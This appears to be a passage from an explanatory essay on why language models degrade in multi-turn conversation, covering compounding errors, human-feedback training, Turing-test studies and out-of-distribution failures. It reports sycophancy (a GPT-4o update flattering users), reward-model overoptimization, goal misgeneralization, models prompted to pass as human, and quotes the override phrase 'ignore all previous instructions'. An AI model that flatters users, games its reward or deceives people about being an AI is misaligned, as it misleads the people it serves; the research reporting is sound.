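The simulated users never got confused or gave up, and they always supplied enough information in the end, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse. They may be right, but the simulated users were also unhelpful in one way. When the model forgot a fact, they carried on with the next one, where a person might have pointed out the mistake.

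### Later models and real questions

Newer models also do worse in conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with the facts in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 percent with complete instructions and 48.5 percent in conversation. Adding a web search or a document store doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss with and without retrieval, and pointed out that splitting up a question also changes which documents the search finds.

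In speech, the size of the loss varies widely between systems. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that listen and talk, found that all four commercial products did worse when facts arrived over several turns than when the same pieces arrived together. Gemini 2.5 Flash's audio version fell from 85 percent on the original questions to 55 percent in conversation, dropping from first place to well behind GPT-4o Realtime, which scored 76.6 percent. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5 percent in every condition, so the loss is avoidable even when a conversation takes several turns.

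Two other tests follow models through a series of questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses medical questions from real patients, reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where models use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7 percent on the opening request to 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. These figures are weaker evidence that errors build up, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. *ToolTurns* also notes that its grader could not see the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked down some answers that correctly reused that evidence.

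### Early guesses and the model's own words

Researchers disagree about why models do worse. Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. Users leave things out, and a model trained to be helpful fills the gaps with what a typical user would want, because raters tend to penalise evasive replies. Guessing early is therefore a sensible response to its training. Liu and colleagues add that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem, because the missing information is not in the conversation.

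The paper's own remedy counts against that last step. A second program, placed between the user and the model, rewrites the whole conversation as one clear request. It works from the same transcript, plus a few general rules drawn from five example tasks of each kind, and it raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6 percent. The facts must therefore have been in the transcript by the end. The model made poor use of them, and training might well fix that.

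In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 real conversations between people and chatbots and had another model check its new replies for errors carried over from earlier replies. The second model found such errors in 104 of 729 turns, or 14 percent. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with one method and later asked for a different method, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

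To rule out length alone as the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested the three most common kinds of error. All 96 cases disappeared. This result is limited because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there, and because most of the earlier replies came from the original chatbots, not from GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the next answer, which is a more useful finding. Deleting the whole history made answers much worse, although 36 percent of the later messages made sense on their own.

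*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows the compounding directly in a simpler task. Each model had a list of words with a number for each. Every turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues then made a chosen share of the earlier totals in the history wrong. With a clean history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less affected. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way will keep making mistakes when the history is full of them.

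Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Yet the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in conversation as the other models. Their replies were also a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning seems to help models avoid slips in a fully specified task, but it did not stop these two from answering before they had the information they needed.

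If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps it completes without a mistake. A model with accuracy *p* at each step has a 50 percent chance of making no mistake over ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

The direct remedy is to collect examples from the situations the learner gets itself into. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary training on the expert's recordings. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. A new learner trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. For driving, the second round adds many examples of cars near the verge, each labelled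 with the steering that would bring the car back.

Suppose the final learner makes errors at an average rate ε in the situations it reaches itself. Let *u* be the largest extra cost of one mistake if the expert took over straight afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

With *u* = 2, an error rate of 0.001 and 50 turns, the bound is 0.1, compared with 2.5 in the earlier worst case. The guarantee is useful only if the expert can recover from mistakes. Otherwise, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound can again grow with the square of the number of turns.

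In dialogue, DAgger would mean asking a pharmacist to read the model's calls and write what it should have said at each turn, including the turns after a mistake. This is slow and expensive, but such examples may be easier to learn from than perfect calls. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which it takes a huge amount of data to learn to copy the expert's first move, but very little to learn to correct a bad one. Similarly, learning to ask "Sorry, which tablets do you mean?" is easier than learning never to misunderstand a caller.

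A model can also supply the corrections itself if it is given the facts in a better form. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) builds on the same model's good performance when all the facts arrive in one message. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, but the model then waited too readily. In the second stage, the model went through conversations using its own replies. At the last turn, it was trained to match, token by token, the probabilities that the original model gave when it had all the facts at once.

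After training on conversations made from a separate set of problems, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance on the maths tasks. A little further training with the same method recovered most of the loss on database and software tool tasks. Training the models to copy a stronger model in the ordinary way did not close the gap. The successful method is close to DAgger, with the fully informed model as the expert, and its results contradict the claim that training cannot solve the problem. However, it depends on tasks that fit into a single message, which excludes many conversations.

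### Whether a conversation can be scored

Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty of writing the right reply for every situation by scoring the replies the model gives. Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that this cannot work for dialogue. A program can learn Go by playing itself millions of times because a machine can score every game. In conversation, they wrote, "There is no winning", or none that a machine could score consistently. They mention XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose designers tried to maximise the number of turns per session, and doubt that anyone would be impressed by the result.

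The objection holds only if someone has to write down what the score measures. Two years earlier, Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown how to avoid this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A good backflip is hard to define in a formula, but people can recognise one. Christiano's team showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do backflips.

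The method trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the comparisons. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply *A* to reply *B*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A reply that scores two points higher than another has a predicted 88 percent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the human choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started.

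Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to a general assistant in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the replies of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. About 70 percent of the time, the reward model correctly predicted the choices of people whose rankings were not in its training data. People agreed with one another about three-quarters of the time, so the score was rough, but it was good enough to improve the model considerably, which is evidence against the claim that there is nothing in dialogue to score.

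Landgrebe and Smith also say, about another method, that no training set could teach a network to tell meaningful utterances from meaningless ones. That would apply to reward models too, but it repeats their argument about coverage and has the same answer. A reward model can judge a reply it hasn't seen before if it has learned what makes replies good.

A reward model does face an unusually hostile shift, however. The language model trains to find replies that score highly, and these include any that the reward model wrongly overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of the human judges, and smaller ones trained on its verdicts. In one experiment, the program generated many replies and picked the one that a small model scored highest. If *d* is the square root of the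 KL divergence between the selected replies and the original ones, the gain in the large model's score followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. True quality rises until *d* reaches α/2β and then falls, while the small model's score keeps going up. At α/β the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline but did not remove it.

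Real reward models also learn human weaknesses. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written replies that agreed with a user's mistake over correct ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blames a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Landgrebe and Smith were right to distrust easy measures such as conversation length.

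Raters who see one reply at a time may also prefer a confident guess to a question, even when the question would have led to a better result three turns later. Shirley Wu and colleagues addressed this problem in *CollabLLM* (2025) by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and scoring the outcome. In a study with 201 people, the resulting model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

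A machine can check the result of some conversations, such as a number, a working program or a correct booking. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero using only rewards based on such checks, and the model's accuracy on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to conversation by automatically splitting maths questions with known answers into several messages. They trained models to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the growing transcript. This considerably reduced the drop in performance over several turns, and the improvement carried over to harder maths and to questions about long documents. No such check exists for a letter of condolence, so its score still has to come from people or from a model of their preferences.

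### Copying against scoring

Many researchers concluded from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), a paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, that training by scoring (reinforcement learning, or RL) teaches rules, while training by copying (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) teaches surface patterns. One task was a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as ten in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

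On the text version of the route task, the model scored 80.8 percent under the new directions before this training. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 percent. On the card game, the model started at 11.5 percent and scored 15 percent after reinforcement learning or 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The model still needed a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because otherwise it did not follow the instructions well enough to earn useful scores.

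Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025). If every training example states the same rule for the picture cards, a learner can ignore the rule and still get every answer right. The word "jump" caused the same difficulty in the experiments on commands, and the remedy is similar. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during supervised fine-tuning, the models could follow new versions of the rules. When the examples also showed the working, the models handled harder puzzles too, and using both changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. At least in the card game, much of the failure therefore came from the examples rather than from copying itself.

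*RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget less of what they could already do after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The amount forgotten depended mainly on how far training had moved the model's replies on the new task from its original ones, measured by the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moves them less because it starts from replies the model already gives. In a small experiment where the researchers could work out which correct answers were closest to the model's own, supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

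Comparisons of the two methods usually change both whether the model copies replies or gets scores and whether it learns from somebody else's conversations or its own. DAgger and the second stage of Chen and colleagues' method combine copying with the learner's own conversations, and both repaired faults left by copying from fixed transcripts. For errors that build up over a conversation, training on the model's own replies may therefore matter more than the choice between copying and scoring.

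## Tests of whether machines converse like people

The usual test of whether a machine converses like a person is the Turing test, or imitation game, which dates from 1950. An interrogator types messages to two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators identify the human no more often than they would by guessing. Task scores don't measure this, because a model can lose marks for behaviour that is normal in conversation. For example, a model that guesses before it has all the facts loses marks on a maths task, but people do this all the time when they talk.

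The game can test two of Landgrebe and Smith's three hurdles, variety and interpretation, because an interrogator can raise any subject and may identify a machine that misunderstands a remark. The original game leaves out voices, faces and the speakers' shared past, but researchers have begun to run versions that include them.

### Five minutes of text

In the three-party game, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) then reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two newer models had passed. The full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer version of the experiment.

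The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Interrogators saw the two chats side by side for up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages. The program delayed the machine's replies to allow for the time a person would need to read and type.

Some models got only a basic prompt with the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after testing five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

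| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked out the human in 77 percent of the ELIZA games, which is evidence against the explanation that a score of 50 percent means they weren't trying.

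Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time. Strictly speaking, the model was therefore distinguishable from a person, since an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 percent of the time. It differed from the human witnesses in ways that made it seem more human than they did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have done as well if they, like the model, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

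To test longer conversations, Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. A typical conversation now had 22 messages. If messages averaged 40 characters, that is 880 characters, beyond the length at which Shieber's lookup machine would run out of storage. The models must therefore have been composing replies to conversations that no dataset contained.

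Jones and Bergen accept that a test might be harder to pass if it lasted an hour or more, used expert interrogators, or had money at stake. They also say that language models learn from feedback as well as from the statistics of text. A pass therefore reflects all of this training and doesn't isolate what supervised learning contributed.

Fewer studies have tested group conversation. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, and asked everyone, including the models, who the humans were. People sometimes mistook models for humans here too, but the experiment had so few participants that it is better evidence that the method works than of how well models do in a group.

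### What interrogators asked about

Interrogators could ask about anything, but in 61 percent of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 percent of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. The results are therefore much better evidence about common kinds of conversation than about rare ones. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something odd, such as random letters, or tried a stock trick like "ignore all previous instructions". Few of them did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, but this pattern is what we would expect if the models were weaker on unusual input.

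Success in the game also depends on things that have little to do with conversational ability. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject and ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. When interrogators explained their verdicts, 27 percent of the reasons concerned style, such as a typing mistake. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human.

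A persona can help a machine pass by making its ignorance believable. A machine playing an introverted teenager can answer a hard question with "no idea lol" and still seem human, but a pharmacy assistant that did the same would be useless. Passing with this persona therefore shows that a model can keep up a casual conversation on whatever comes up, but not that it knows enough to handle rare cases. Failure with the basic prompt is just as hard to interpret, because judges can identify a model as a machine when it is too polite and well informed.

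Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was told to seem human but evidently could not work out how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish experiment below suggests that this may no longer be true.

### Differences that people miss

Two witnesses' words may follow different distributions even when an interrogator can't tell the witnesses apart. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, picked the human conversation in 89 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 percent and GPT-5.5 in 76 percent, compared with 55 percent for the original interrogators.

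The persona misled both language models and people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 percent of the time when the machine had no persona and 59 percent when it had one. Human interrogators were right 69 and 40 percent of the time, respectively. GPTZero did about equally well in both cases, because it relies on how predictable each word is and very little on the witness's character. It had trouble only with ELIZA, whose rules don't produce text like a language model's. The two language models identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues add that the best judges were newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text by them.

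The models' side of the conversation still differs measurably from a human's, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Landgrebe and Smith's standard was to match human expectations, and a model can meet it despite differences that no listener notices. But those differences could add up in very long conversations.

### Conversation among people with a shared background

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online participants. They could ask about campus slang or where to get lunch, and the human witnesses, who were fellow students, would usually know the answer. Jones and Bergen think this shared knowledge may explain the difference, although the students did better with nearly every kind of question. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over another student more than two-thirds of the time.

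Landgrebe and Smith's remark about Paris and Abbeville also concerns common ground. The models' prompts supplied some of it by including facts that the human witnesses already knew, such as the payment for taking part or the psychology courses on offer that term. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can use background knowledge that somebody has written down, but weaker evidence that it can use background that nobody records.

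Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, chose a setting where they expected a model to fail. Finnish makes up much less of the training text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier imitation game between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Segersven and Henttonen registered in advance their prediction that judges would beat chance.

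Thirty-six people finished the game in May 2026. Each judge sent every question to both another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers together. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only about five questions. Contrary to the prediction, 17 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count.

There were too few games to measure the judges' accuracy precisely. Excluding the three undecided judges, 17 of 33 verdicts were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. Finnish judges clearly could not spot the model reliably, but they may have had some skill that a larger experiment would detect. The model also had an unfair advantage, because its prompt told it how long the human's answer was so that length would not give it away.

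In their explanations, sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They relied on it in 23 verdicts on single answers and were right twice. In one game, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One recommended taking up exercise early and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what other people think, left out a comma and used a slang form of "go". The judge decided the second witness was human because of its style, but it was the model. In earlier games between people, language had been the best way to catch an impostor.

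Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona prompt from a description of the experiment. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids well-balanced arguments. This counts against Bergen's suggestion, at least for a newer model prompted about the matter.

Some kinds of shared background are still difficult. Segersven and Henttonen mention a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, and they note that the training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Far less has been written about what a climber feels halfway up a wall, so the two findings are consistent if models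 talk well about experiences that many people have described. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a machine would need a body would then hold only for some subjects.

### Voices and faces

Landgrebe and Smith were mainly concerned with spoken conversation, and machines did worst at speech. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine systems that listen and talk. The conversations lasted 20 to 60 seconds and covered ten everyday topics. In an online game, 397 people then listened to recordings, one at a time, and decided whether the second speaker was human.

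Across 2,968 judgments, listeners took the nine systems for human between 7 and 31 percent of the time. They recognised real people as human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. These rates aren't directly comparable with the text results, because the listeners only overheard the conversations and weren't choosing between a human and a machine.

The researchers' choices probably narrowed the gap. They told many of the systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother or a friend back from holiday, and discarded recordings in which a system said it was an AI. They evened out the pauses. They also removed many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems couldn't do that.

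Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features to find out what distinguished the machines from humans. The systems came close to human level at remembering what had been said and moving logically from one turn to the next. They were much weaker at rhythm, intonation, stress and emotion, and at having a believable personality. They rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

Voice quality only partly explained why listeners could tell the systems from people. Li and colleagues also made artificial conversations by having speech software read out scripts, some taken from real conversations and some written by GPT-4o. Listeners took these conversations for human more often than they did those with most of the nine systems, though less often than those between real people.

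The findings agree with part of Landgrebe and Smith's case. Text contains plenty of information about what to say next but very little about how to say it, so a system built on a language model can follow a conversation and still sound wrong. But sound, unlike a listener's private interpretation of a remark, can be recorded, so more data can reduce the shortage of suitable recordings.

The result is also old for this field. Li and colleagues collected their judgments up to September 2025, on systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A year later the San Francisco company Tavus announced Griffin-Lite, which talks over live video and generates its own face, voice and gestures. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026) reports that 26 of the 54 people who had a one-minute video call with it, or 48 percent, thought they were talking to a real person. In the same test, only 2.4 percent thought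 so of the company's previous system.

Most earlier systems converted speech to text, passed the text to a language model, and then generated a synthetic voice and face. These steps added delays and lost the speaker's tone. Griffin-Lite takes in sound and video continuously and decides, more than once a second, whether to speak, nod along, interrupt or wait. It did better than the publicly available models on an Nvidia benchmark for conversations in which both sides can talk at once, and its output scored close to the human reference level, but it responded more slowly than people do.

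The 48 percent figure comes from the company's own test, in which calls lasted only a minute. To interpret it, we also need to know how often people would recognise a real caller as real. If that rate were 70 to 87 percent, as in the speech test, Griffin-Lite would still be well short of human level. The rise from 2.4 percent is harder to dismiss. It happened within one generation of one company's systems, which suggests that facial expression and timing were engineering problems, at least for short calls.

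### Imitating someone the interrogator knows

None of these experiments involved people who knew each other. Old friends rely on years of shared history, much of which nobody has written down. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Turing's game in which the machine has to imitate one particular person.

Researchers built a system to imitate a member of their team, using a language model that could search ten years of his messages. The interrogators were 20 of his friends and colleagues, and each round lasted up to ten minutes. In ten rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be him, and the interrogators chose the system as the real man seven times. In 20 rounds, it competed against the man himself, and they chose him 13 times.

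Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but the samples are too small to show that the system was as convincing as the original. A score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with friends recognising him between about 43 and 82 percent of the time.

The rules also barred the questions that would have been hardest for the machine. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking something like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Such questions would have made the game trivial between people, but they also depend on shared history. Without them, the experiment mainly tested whether the system could reproduce the author's style and personality.

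Other research suggests that it matters a lot whether the judges know the person being imitated. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment called the Individual Turing Test, which also used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Its imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances, who could still tell which replies were his. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite 19 studies of "digital twins", models that had each received one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers.

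A machine standing in for a particular person would have serious difficulty with that person's acquaintances. Most conversation does not require a machine to do this. A person who moves to a new town can talk with people there without any shared history, and a machine could do the same, either as itself or as a stranger. It would, however, have to build up its own history with the people it talked to and remember it for years, which no test of a few minutes can measure.

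## How and why models fail outside their training distribution

Most interrogators in the imitation game made small talk, which resembles much of the text that language models are trained on. Inputs unlike the training data can cause failures that ordinary tests miss. These failures can look strange, as they do in a small puzzle-solving model.

### A puzzle solver that fails on easy puzzles

In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to solve the puzzle by next-token prediction. Each training example was a starting board written as 16 tokens, followed by the moves of a "teacher" program and a full stop to mark the end. He used a million examples, each from a random board.

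The model solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new boards, nearly always with exactly the teacher's moves. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so memorising answers could explain little of this success. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

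Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. These easy boards had a nonzero but very small probability under the training distribution.

Every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had seen such boards a million times. But they always came after a long run of moves, so an input that began with one was unfamiliar as a whole, even though the position of the tiles was familiar. Similarly, a pharmacy assistant trained on complete calls might mishandle a caller who rings back after a dropped line and begins with "So can I take it or not?"

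Adding easy boards to the training set would probably cure the fault, but only if somebody noticed that they were missing.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. One example is using the word "george" to classify email in the spam collection. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical example, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous.

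Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the test cases come from the same collection as the training cases and contain the same clue. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes this problem in programs that detect fake news and sarcasm, where text length had become a clue to the label. It recommends testing on at least one other collection and checking that accuracy doesn't depend on length.

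Language models can use the form of a sentence in the same way. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo 2, a family of open models, on various kinds of facts. Each kind, such as which country a place is in, always appeared in its own grammatical pattern. The largest model then got 94 percent of facts right in their usual pattern but only 40 percent in a pattern used for another kind of fact. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites and kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93 percent of the time.

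In the most striking example, a model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This result was not typical. When random words filled the pattern, the largest model gave the stored answer only 13 percent of the time, so it still made some use of meaning.

Newer models also rely on shortcuts. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly every time.

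Li and colleagues point out that even "drive" is weak evidence of understanding, because a model might simply favour driving. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reverses the sensible answer. Let *p*_A be how often a model picks the more cautious option when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*_R how often it picks that option when the constraint is gone. Their measure, selectivity, is

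$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always picks the cautious option gets every question that calls for caution right but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on those questions but also picked the cautious option 18 percent of the time when it didn't need to, so its selectivity was 0.82. GPT-5.4's was 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. One of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher than the raters.

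The researchers also varied the distance in the car-wash question for seven open models. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way whether the person wanted to wash the car or get a coffee. Needing the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount at every distance, but for six of the models this was too little to change the answer at short distances. The models treated the need for the car as one influence among others, when it should have determined the answer.

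### Equal in testing, different in use

Two models trained on the same data can do equally well in testing and still behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models with equally good test scores. With the skin lesions, using the ink marks improved test results, so training on that data favoured the wrong rule. In an underspecified process, a good rule may score just as well as a bad one, and which one the model learns depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training starts from.

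*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely on other kinds of examples. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

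A standard test can easily miss such a difference. If swapped pairs make up 1 percent of the questions, a model that gets them all right scores only one percentage point higher than an otherwise equal model that gets them all wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in medical imaging, in predictions from health records and in other applications. They recommend stress tests, which check how a model handles particular kinds of input that matter in use. Today's large models handle sentences about doctors and lawyers easily, but training one costs so much that hardly anyone can repeat it 100 times to see what else might vary between runs. That makes stress tests more important, though they still depend on someone thinking of the right inputs.

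### Answers pulled towards probable text

A language model learns which texts are likely, and this can affect its answer even when the right answer doesn't depend on likelihood. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and four co-authors, tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Although the decoding procedure is the same for every message, the model decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

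Probability theory explains why an uncertain decoder would choose an ordinary sentence over an odd one that fits the letters better. Suppose the evidence from the letters favours the odd sentence by 20 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more likely in general. The ordinary sentence is then the better guess, by 50 to 1. Guessing this way is sensible on a noisy telephone line but wrong for a cipher, because careful work on a cipher removes all doubt.

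The same team later tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 percent on the most probable messages to 47 percent on the least probable. A model that can write and run a short decoding program avoids the problem if it copies the result correctly. In dialogue, the bias toward probable text is often useful, because people usually mean the likely thing. It does harm when a caller has an unusual condition and the model answers the usual question instead.

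### Skill that carries over without the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

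The agent capably pursued the wrong goal, going right instead of getting the coin, so the failure was not ordinary incompetence. The reward was not badly chosen either, since it was always for getting the coin. But going right earned the same points in every training level. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agent considerably more likely to collect it.

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement, but learning from examples can leave the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralisation* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave the language model Gopher some sample dialogues. In each one, the computer had to work out a sum with unknown quantities and began by asking the user for their values. When a user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher's reply was "What's 6?" The samples were equally consistent with asking for whatever information is needed and with always asking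 a question first.

The remedy is to include cases that separate the two goals, as with the puzzle boards. Designers can do this for a coin, but it is much harder for a chatbot, because its training may contain many goals that normally go together, such as being right and sounding sure, and a tester can infer its goal only from its behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

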